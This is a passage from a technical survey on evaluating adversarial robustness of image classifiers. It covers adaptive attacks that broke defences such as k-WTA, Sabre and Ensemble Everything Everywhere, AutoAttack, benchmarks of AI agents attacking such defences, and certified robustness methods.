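Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked whether k-WTA could at least protect a network whose weights are secret. They gave the attacker some or all of the training images and let it query the defended network for their labels. The attacker trained a substitute network on those labels to imitate the defended one, then used the substitute to run a transfer attack. In a simpler version, the attacker trained the substitute on the original labels and made no queries.

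The experiment used a ResNet-56 with k-WTA and no adversarial training, to isolate the effect of k-WTA. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made with MIM.

| Attacker's data | Undefended | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 1% of images, with queries | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% of images, with queries | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% of images, with queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
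| 75% of images, with queries | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| All images, with queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

When the attacker could not query the network, k-WTA made no difference. In the original transfer test, by contrast, the k-WTA network kept 62.6% accuracy and the ReLU network 18.9%, although the two studies used different networks and attacks. When the attacker could query the network and had at least a quarter of the images, k-WTA was 12 to 26 points worse than no defence.

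Mahmood and colleagues attribute the worse results on CIFAR-10 to lower clean accuracy, which they trace to a difference between two software libraries. The k-WTA network was 5.3 points less accurate before any attack, which may explain part of the 26-point gap but seems too small to explain all of it. On Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy was almost the same, k-WTA was 4.8 points worse under the strongest version of the attack. There is no sign on either data set that k-WTA protects a network from an attacker who can't see its weights.

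These results also show why the original transfer tests were weak. An attacker with all the training images reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy to 38.5% using an ordinary substitute network and to 13.5% using a substitute trained to imitate the k-WTA network.

### Later work on sparse activations

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a check that would have exposed the problem before publication. For each test image, the check replaces only the last layer of the defended network and trains the new layer to separate random points well inside the budget from random points on its edge. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each of the edge points is an adversarial example by construction, so an adequate attack should find one.

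Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on 13 published defences, including k-WTA, and passed an attack only if it succeeded on at least 95% of images. The original attacks on k-WTA failed the test, but a later attack that breaks the defence passed. The test suits k-WTA well because it keeps the defence's activations, so an attack faces the same jumps. The team concluded that, among defences without a formal guarantee, only adversarial training and its variants had withstood stronger attacks by then.

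Other researchers have kept working on activations in which units compete. Local winner-takes-all divides a layer into small blocks and keeps only the strongest unit in each. Xiao and colleagues had found it less robust than k-WTA, with 3.7% accuracy compared with 13.1% on an ordinary ResNet-18. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) adds randomness to the competition and suggests that the sparse output may be crucial to robustness. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) combines random competition with PGD adversarial training and reports state-of-the-art robustness to strong white-box and black-box attacks.

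A network that picks its winners at random is harder to evaluate than a k-WTA network, because its output can change between runs as well as jump between nearby inputs. A convincing attack would have to average over both runs and nearby inputs. The adversarial training needs checking too, since PGD may have produced poor training examples here as well.

*MeanSparse* (2024) changes a network only after training, by subtracting the mean from the inputs to its activation functions and then making them sparser. One of its test networks, a ResNet-18 with a smooth activation function, was already robust before this change, with 49.12% accuracy under APGD on CIFAR-10. This approach avoids the failure that ruined k-WTA's adversarial training, because the network learns from its adversarial examples before its activations are altered.

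## Why does each defence need its own attack, and can that work be automated?

Defences fail for different reasons, so an attack that exposes one can miss the weakness in another. The smoothed attack that broke k-WTA, for example, would not help against a network whose only fault is a rounding error in its output layer. To design an adaptive attack, an evaluator first works out what stops standard attacks on the defence, then changes the attack to get around it.

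k-WTA was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. All had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, and the team chose them to represent different ideas. They got past all 13 using only techniques that were already well known. They contacted the designers before publishing, and all but one of the 13 teams acknowledged that the attacks worked.

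Most of these designers had already run adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, since they describe three of the 13 defences as having no adaptive test. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

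Some of the defences kept part of their accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images and averages the results, had about 57% accuracy in its designers' adaptive test and 43.9% in the new one. The adversarially trained network it was built on had 42.5% without the blending, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

### What the successful attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close as they could to plain gradient descent and added parts only when the simpler version failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack isn't working. Six other themes recur in their account:

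- Attack the whole defence, including any pre-processing. One defence compressed each image before classifying it, but its designers had tested it with adversarial examples made for the bare classifier. An existing attack, run through the compression as well, needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as on an undefended network.
- Find the part that matters. One classifier added up four terms to score each class, and only one of them differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone cut accuracy below 5%.
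- Choose an objective that is easy to optimise. Aiming at each wrong class in turn often works better than aiming at any wrong class.
- Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
- Try different search methods, including some that don't use gradients.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, use a strong attack to generate the training examples. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept only 32% accuracy with adversarial training. The same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

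A badly chosen loss can make even a perfect search fail. One of the 13 defences gives each class its own detector network and picks the class whose detector has the highest score. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose that the image shows a cat and that "dog" is the only serious rival:

| Perturbation | Cat score | Dog score | Designers' loss | Dog minus cat | Label |
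|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | Cat |
| A | 8 | 7 | 7 | −1 | Cat |
| B | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Dog |

An attack that maximises the designers' loss selects A, which fails, over B, which succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the gap between the score of a chosen wrong class and the highest score among the other classes, for each wrong class in turn. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

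The right loss can also depend on how a network arranges its features. Another of the defences gives each class a fixed centre in the network's internal space. It trains the network to place every image near the centre of its class, and labels a new image by the nearest centre. The designers attacked it through a softmax of the distances. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap that makes the usual loss very hard to optimise. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and simply pulled the image's features towards each wrong centre μᵢ, by minimising

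‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

where g(x) is the position of the image x in the internal space. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The new internal geometry had made adversarial examples harder to find with the usual loss, but they were still within the budget for almost every image.

### Two defences that combine networks

Verma and Swami proposed a defence in 2019 that borrows error-correcting codes from telecommunications. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and a separate network predicts each digit. The defence then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. Here is a small code for four classes and six networks:

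| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | 000000 |
| Dog | 111100 |
| Ship | 001111 |
| Frog | 110011 |

Any two codewords differ in four places, so if one network gets its digit wrong, the closest codeword is still the right one. An attacker has to fool two networks to force a tie and three to change the answer. Each network learns to divide the classes differently, which should make a perturbation aimed at one less likely to fool the others.

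The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. They cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. But no defence can keep 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so the attack must have been failing.

Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code. It passed each network's output through a sigmoid, which flattens out at both ends, and then took a logarithm. The attack's loss then took a second logarithm. Much of this cancels out mathematically, but in computer arithmetic it made the gradients unstable. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a loss based on the gap between logits. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, which brought accuracy below 5%.

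The other defence, ensemble diversity, trains several ResNet-20 networks together and averages their probabilities. An extra term in the training loss rewards the networks for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Each network's probabilities for the wrong classes form a vector, and the reward grows with the volume that these vectors span. The volume is zero if two of the vectors point the same way.

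Nothing in this design should spoil the gradients. But the designers had used only ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' test | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5% |
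| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, so it can find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

In the designers' own results, BIM had done more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in their starting points. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε. BIM starts from the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the budget. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that begins at −0.5ε can get no further than +0.5ε. That may be why PGD did worse. If so, the result was a sign that the steps were too few or too small.

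Neither repair would have worked on the other defence. Extra steps are little use when the gradients are numerically unstable, and the diverse ensemble had no faulty output layer to remove. Tramèr and colleagues generalise this in an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which holds that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They advise using attacks from earlier papers only as a sanity check.

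### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to do as well as the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. It changes the network at both its input and its output.

The defence makes four versions of each input image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise, shifts the images slightly, changes their contrast and colour, and gives the network all four at once. The idea comes partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

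The defence combines predictions from many layers at its output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152 and found that an image altered to fool the last layer left most of the earlier layers' predictions intact. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at several resolutions.

A plain average of the layers would be easy to exploit, because one badly fooled layer can outweigh the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, limits the influence of any single layer. Suppose that three layers score a picture of a cat, and that an attacker has fooled the third:

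| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 8 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

The mean gives "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which produces the adjusted columns. It next subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, but these are all 0 here, so this step changes nothing. It then takes the median for each class, which gives "cat". When the predictions come from the layers of one network, CrossMax uses the third-highest score instead of the median.

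The evidence for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence looked strong. They tested it with the version of AutoAttack meant for networks with random behaviour, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A combination of three of their networks kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. The best RobustBench scores at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the defence's results to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points.

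They also showed that a targeted attack with no limit on the perturbation produced recognisable images of the target class. Earlier researchers had seen the same effect in robust networks. The result suggested that the gradients were informative, at least for large perturbations.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and first ran two checks. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of them caused by the random changes to the input. They also ran a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which alters the last layer so that an adversarial example must exist. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases.

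They then built their own attack. The table shows the remaining accuracy at each stage on 100 images from each data set, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
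| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain mean made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attacker made the adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that averaged the layers, then used them on the real defence. CrossMax takes each class's score from one layer at a time, and that layer can change as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had intended this "cat-and-mouse" effect, but it mostly hindered the search for adversarial examples. Averaging avoids this problem because every layer contributes to every gradient.

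Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination of three networks that had scored 71.9%, because its weights and training code were not public. That combination uses the same CrossMax step and random inputs, so its score probably has the same fault. The remaining 11% and 14% are upper bounds. The case also weakens the argument that recognisable pictures are evidence of robustness. Robust networks often produce them, but so did this network, which had little robustness.

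### Attacks have bugs too

The first version of the re-evaluation was wrong because its attack exceeded the perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after k stages a pixel could have moved by k times 8/255. The final perturbations were ten times too large, almost a third of the full pixel range. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues corrected both the attack and their claims.

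Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to test them against the original defence. Anyone who designs a defence should insist on this check when someone claims to have broken it.

### Four versions of Sabre

Bugs in the test of a defence are probably more dangerous, because they make the defence look robust and give its designers little reason to look for them. Sabre filters and reconstructs each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, presented it in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, and reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke it by changing one line of code. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke all three.

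| Version | Why the attack had failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a usable gradient with a worse one | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Another rounding step had a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | The gradient pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reversed the attack's steps | 4% |

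BPDA substitutes an approximate gradient for a missing one. Using it was a mistake in the first test, but it fixed the second. No fixed rule about when to use BPDA would have worked for both, so the evaluator had to look at what the code did.

The second version's rounding step was supposed to imitate rounding while keeping a useful gradient. Between its jumps, the output fell slightly as the input rose, so an attacker who followed the gradient moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini attacked a CIFAR-10 network that he had trained with the designers' code, because they had not yet released their own trained network. On MNIST, where this version rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, the attack succeeded on only 21% of digits. Simple rounding without Sabre does better, with a reported attack success rate of 13%.

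The published results already contained warning signs. Sabre kept about 93% accuracy against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible if the attack is competent. On a dataset of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD.

In their reply, which Carlini prints in full, Sabre's designers say they took an adaptive attack to mean the best of several existing attacks for each input, and left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work. They also argue that although damaging perturbations must exist at a budget of 0.5, an attack might not find them. That is true, but such a failure would be a reason to doubt the attack rather than to credit the defence.

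### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove one source of error, the evaluator's choice of settings. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, also aimed at nine wrong classes
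- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, to explore widely. It checks its progress at set points, such as after 22, 41 and 57 steps of a 100-step run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

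The scale-free loss is, in its basic form,

loss = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the true class. For a cat with logits of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 5 for "ship", the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so large logits can't stall this attack as they stalled PGD in the rescaling experiment. It doesn't solve the problem of a tanh on each logit, because a tanh squeezes large logits together instead of scaling them all equally.

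RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published models at the same budget. This avoids the mismatched attacks that make many comparisons between papers unreliable. Its best scores in August 2024, quoted above, both came from adversarially trained networks.

The ranking is most reliable for conventional networks, such as the adversarially trained one in the first section, and less so for unusual architectures. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack but only 13.6% under the adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences they studied, and that on two of these it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

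Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one. A designer who has changed a network's structure should run AutoAttack, then check whether anything in the new structure might stop its four attacks from working.

### Can AI agents do the work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defence. Their argument is strong for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, because a designer can always build a defence that the program doesn't handle. The argument is weaker for an AI agent that can read a defence's code, write an attack, see how it fails and try again.

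The Sabre case gave a small sign of this. Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist for evaluating defences and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, and directed it to particular passages or figures. GPT-4 correctly explained why the accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the rise in accuracy under attack were suspicious.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could attack defences without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of a set of exercise-style defences and 37% of real ones. Among single models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%.

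An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the benchmark. The exercises are 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear. The real set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, but could not get most of those defences to run. For each defence, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

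The agents in that version worked through four stages. The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, for which the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each stage.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack (FGSM) work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack (PGD) work | 11 |

The largest group of failures came before the attack began. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't contain. These failures came from trouble with old, untidy software and had little to do with understanding defences. In other cases, the agent obtained a useless gradient and never found out why, which is the part of the work that takes an expert's judgement.

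The 37% is hard to interpret as a share of what was possible. Some of the defences may be partly robust, and no attack could break those by the benchmark's definition. For example, the adversarially trained network in the first section would count as unbroken, because its 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack is just above the benchmark's threshold of 43.65%. But successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

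The 37% figure is also from mid-2025, and the best single agent's score on real defences rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions of the paper. AI agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, where many of the failures occurred, so 37% is probably well below what the best agents could do at the end of 2026. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier methods.

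These results refute the strongest form of the 2020 claim, because agents have broken real defences without a person designing each attack. The claim that no automated tool can thoroughly evaluate every defence still holds for the agents of 2025, which failed on most of the real defences. Even so, they are cheap enough to be useful. In the earlier version of the benchmark, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A designer could run several agents on a new architecture before publishing it and use a separate program to check any adversarial examples they produce. If the agents find none, the designer still has to find out whether the network's robustness or its code stopped them.

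## What can be proved about robustness without trusting an attack?

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A certificate is a proof of a lower bound, called the certified radius. A poor certificate gives a radius that is too small, so it may underestimate the network's robustness, but it can't overestimate it unless there is a mistake in the proof or in the code that computes the radius.

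### Networks that cannot change quickly

A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit, L, on how fast its output can change. For a network with logits F(x), in the ℓ2 norm, this means

‖F(x + r) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖r‖₂

for every input x and perturbation r. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next. A perturbation can change the label only if it closes this gap. The smallest movement of the logits that does so lowers the top one by M/2 and raises its rival by M/2, which is a distance of √((M/2)² + (M/2)²), or M/√2. The logits move at most L times as far as the input, so the label cannot change within

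R = M / (√2 L)

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derived this radius and proposed a way to enlarge it during training. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no gradients.

If a two-class network has a single score f, the certified radius is |f|/L. For the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, L is 5 and the score at (1, 1) is 5, so the certificate gives the exact distance, 1. Replacing f with tanh(10f), which left DeepFool without a gradient, shrinks the certified radius to 0.02, because the steepest slope is now 50 and the score is almost 1. A k-WTA network has jumps in its output, so it has no finite L and this method can't certify a radius for it.

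Most ordinary networks have a finite L, but its value is unknown. A linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU's is 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but this bound is usually far too large. If each of 20 layers can double a length, the bound is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

Designers avoid this by building networks whose layers all have a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. *Lipschitz Thinking*, by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), surveys the methods. A penalty in the training loss pushes the weights towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it. A formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one, so training can adjust θ freely. Another method restricts the optimiser to orthogonal matrices, as Hu, Hu and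 Fredrikson (2026) did in *LipNeXt*. Their network also replaces ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some signals, and convolutions with shifts of the image's features.

Like the defences in earlier sections, these architectural changes alter a network's geometry, but they come with a bound that anyone can compute. They also rule out some popular designs, such as the standard attention layer in a transformer, which has no finite L. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

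Training has to produce large margins as well as limit the Lipschitz constant L, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii. For example, the loss max(0, √2 L ε − M) penalizes a small margin M and is zero once an image is certified at the target radius ε.

A large margin is not evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

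### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier, because it treats the network as a black box. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

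R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst network that fits these probabilities. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. With two classes, the network that suffers most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to it, 1.28σ from the original input. The probability of the original label is then

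Φ(1.28 − d/σ)

In the worst case, the network's probability of returning the original class under noise falls from 90% to 75% when the input moves a distance of 0.3, and to 50% at 0.64. Every other network with the same starting probabilities does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also showed that a larger radius can't be proved from the probabilities alone. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains larger radii by also using a Lipschitz constant for the network.

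Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The sample size also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a noise level (σ) of 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. A σ of 1 gave 44% clean accuracy and certified 12% at a radius of 3. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise between inputs because no single level works well at both small and large radii.

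The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. An evaluator who smooths two architectures and compares their certified radii learns which one classifies noisy images better, but little about where either network's own decision boundaries lie. A smoothed k-WTA network could have a valid certificate even if the network inside it were as easy to fool as before.

### Solving small networks exactly

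A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, one for each pattern of units switched on and off. A solver can rule out whole groups of pieces until it has either found an adversarial example within a given distance or proved that there is none. Repeating this at different distances gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example, to any chosen precision. But the number of patterns can double with each extra unit, which limits the method to small networks.

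*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a solver to test adversarial training as a defence. On an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and an adversarially trained copy, the solver searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would move each of ten digits into each of the nine wrong classes. It finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave averages of 0.042 and 0.18, so it would have led to nearly the same conclusion.

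Despite the average gain, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the original in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases may not be typical, because the solver ran out of time on more than half of the original network's cases.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used exact distances to check the attacks. They trained 18 small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, and ran seven attacks and an exact solver on about 2,250 images from each data set. The table shows how far each attack's average ℓ∞ distance exceeded the true one when the attack's settings favoured accuracy over speed.

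| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Shortest from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10, which is surprising given its poor results on larger networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were very small, and those with ordinary training classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. The result supports combining attacks more than it supports relying on DeepFool. Brendel-Bethge alone overestimated the CIFAR-10 distances about sixfold, but adding it to the other attacks made the combined estimate slightly more accurate.

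The combined attacks were also less accurate on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, for all six architectures. The largest difference was on one MNIST network, where the error rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. An evaluator using these attacks would therefore have slightly overstated the benefit of adversarial training.

The whole study took about 45,000 core-hours. Marro and Lombardi left out about 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results because the solver had not found the exact minimum, and the attacks may have done worse on those.

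An exact solver could also show whether the capped ReLU units that Sooksatra and colleagues tested make a network robust or merely stop PGD. A unit capped at a constant c is itself a combination of two ReLUs:

min(ReLU(z), c) = c − ReLU(c − ReLU(z))

A solver built for ReLU networks can therefore handle it if the network is small enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences on small networks in this way, since a defence that doesn't work on a hard data set will probably fail on an easy one too. Success on a small network is weaker evidence, because the defence may not work at a larger scale.

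For larger networks, verifiers replace each ReLU with a simpler region that contains all its possible outputs. This is faster and still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound is often loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such bounds with PGD's upper bounds on ten MNIST digits. PGD's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to be easy to verify.

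### Putting the two bounds together

If a network has a certified radius of 0.71 at some input and an attack succeeds at 0.95, the distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two. The evaluator doesn't know which bound is loose, but the error in either is at most 0.24. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses attacks in this way to check how tight its Lipschitz certificates are.

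The same bounds can prove that an architectural change helped:

| Original network | Changed network | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.90 | The boundary moved away by at least 0.05 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.90 | Nothing proved |

In the second row, the true distances might be 0.38 before the change and 0.31 after it, so the change could have made the network easier to fool.

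Proving an improvement requires only two of the four numbers, the original network's upper bound and the changed network's lower bound. The evaluator attacks the original network and certifies the changed one, so no one has to attack the network whose gradients the change may have spoiled. DeepFool is good enough for the original, because overestimating the distance only raises the lower bound that the changed network needs.

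The two CIFAR-10 networks that Brau and colleagues compared pass this test on the image they used. The ordinary network's boundary was at most 0.07 away and the 1-Lipschitz network's was at least 0.24 away, more than three times as far. Cohen and colleagues compared robust accuracy in a similar way, certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. They used DeepFool to put an upper bound on an undefended network's robust accuracy, plotted it beside the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, and found that the smoothed classifier was substantially more robust.

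This proves that one network is more robust than another, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the networks also differ in training or data, the evaluator still needs the controls described earlier to attribute the difference in robustness to the architecture.

An attack can also expose a faulty certificate. If it finds an adversarial example inside the certified radius, either the proof or the code is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws let it certify a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that a common method for estimating how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

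### How much the best certificates guarantee

The strongest Lipschitz results of 2026 come from Hu and colleagues. Their largest CIFAR-10 network has 512 million weights and was trained partly on synthetic images. The table compares it with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues attacked in the same norm. Paiton and colleagues measured the ResNet-50's accuracy at ℓ2 distances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last column gives the range that contains each budget.

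| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy, LipNeXt | Accuracy under attack, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 90.8% |
| 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 80% to 86% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 65% to 80% |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 65% to 80% |

At the two smaller budgets, the proved accuracy is within the range measured by attack, and the attack figures may be too high. At the largest budget, the proved accuracy is at least nine points lower than the accuracy measured by attack. Stronger adversarially trained networks than this ResNet-50 exist, so the accuracy lost by requiring a proof is probably greater than the table shows.

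On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certified 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% with 41.0% clean accuracy. Both have about 2 billion weights, yet both were less accurate on clean images than GoogLeNet, the undefended network from 2014, which classified 68.7% of ImageNet images correctly in the DeepFool tests.

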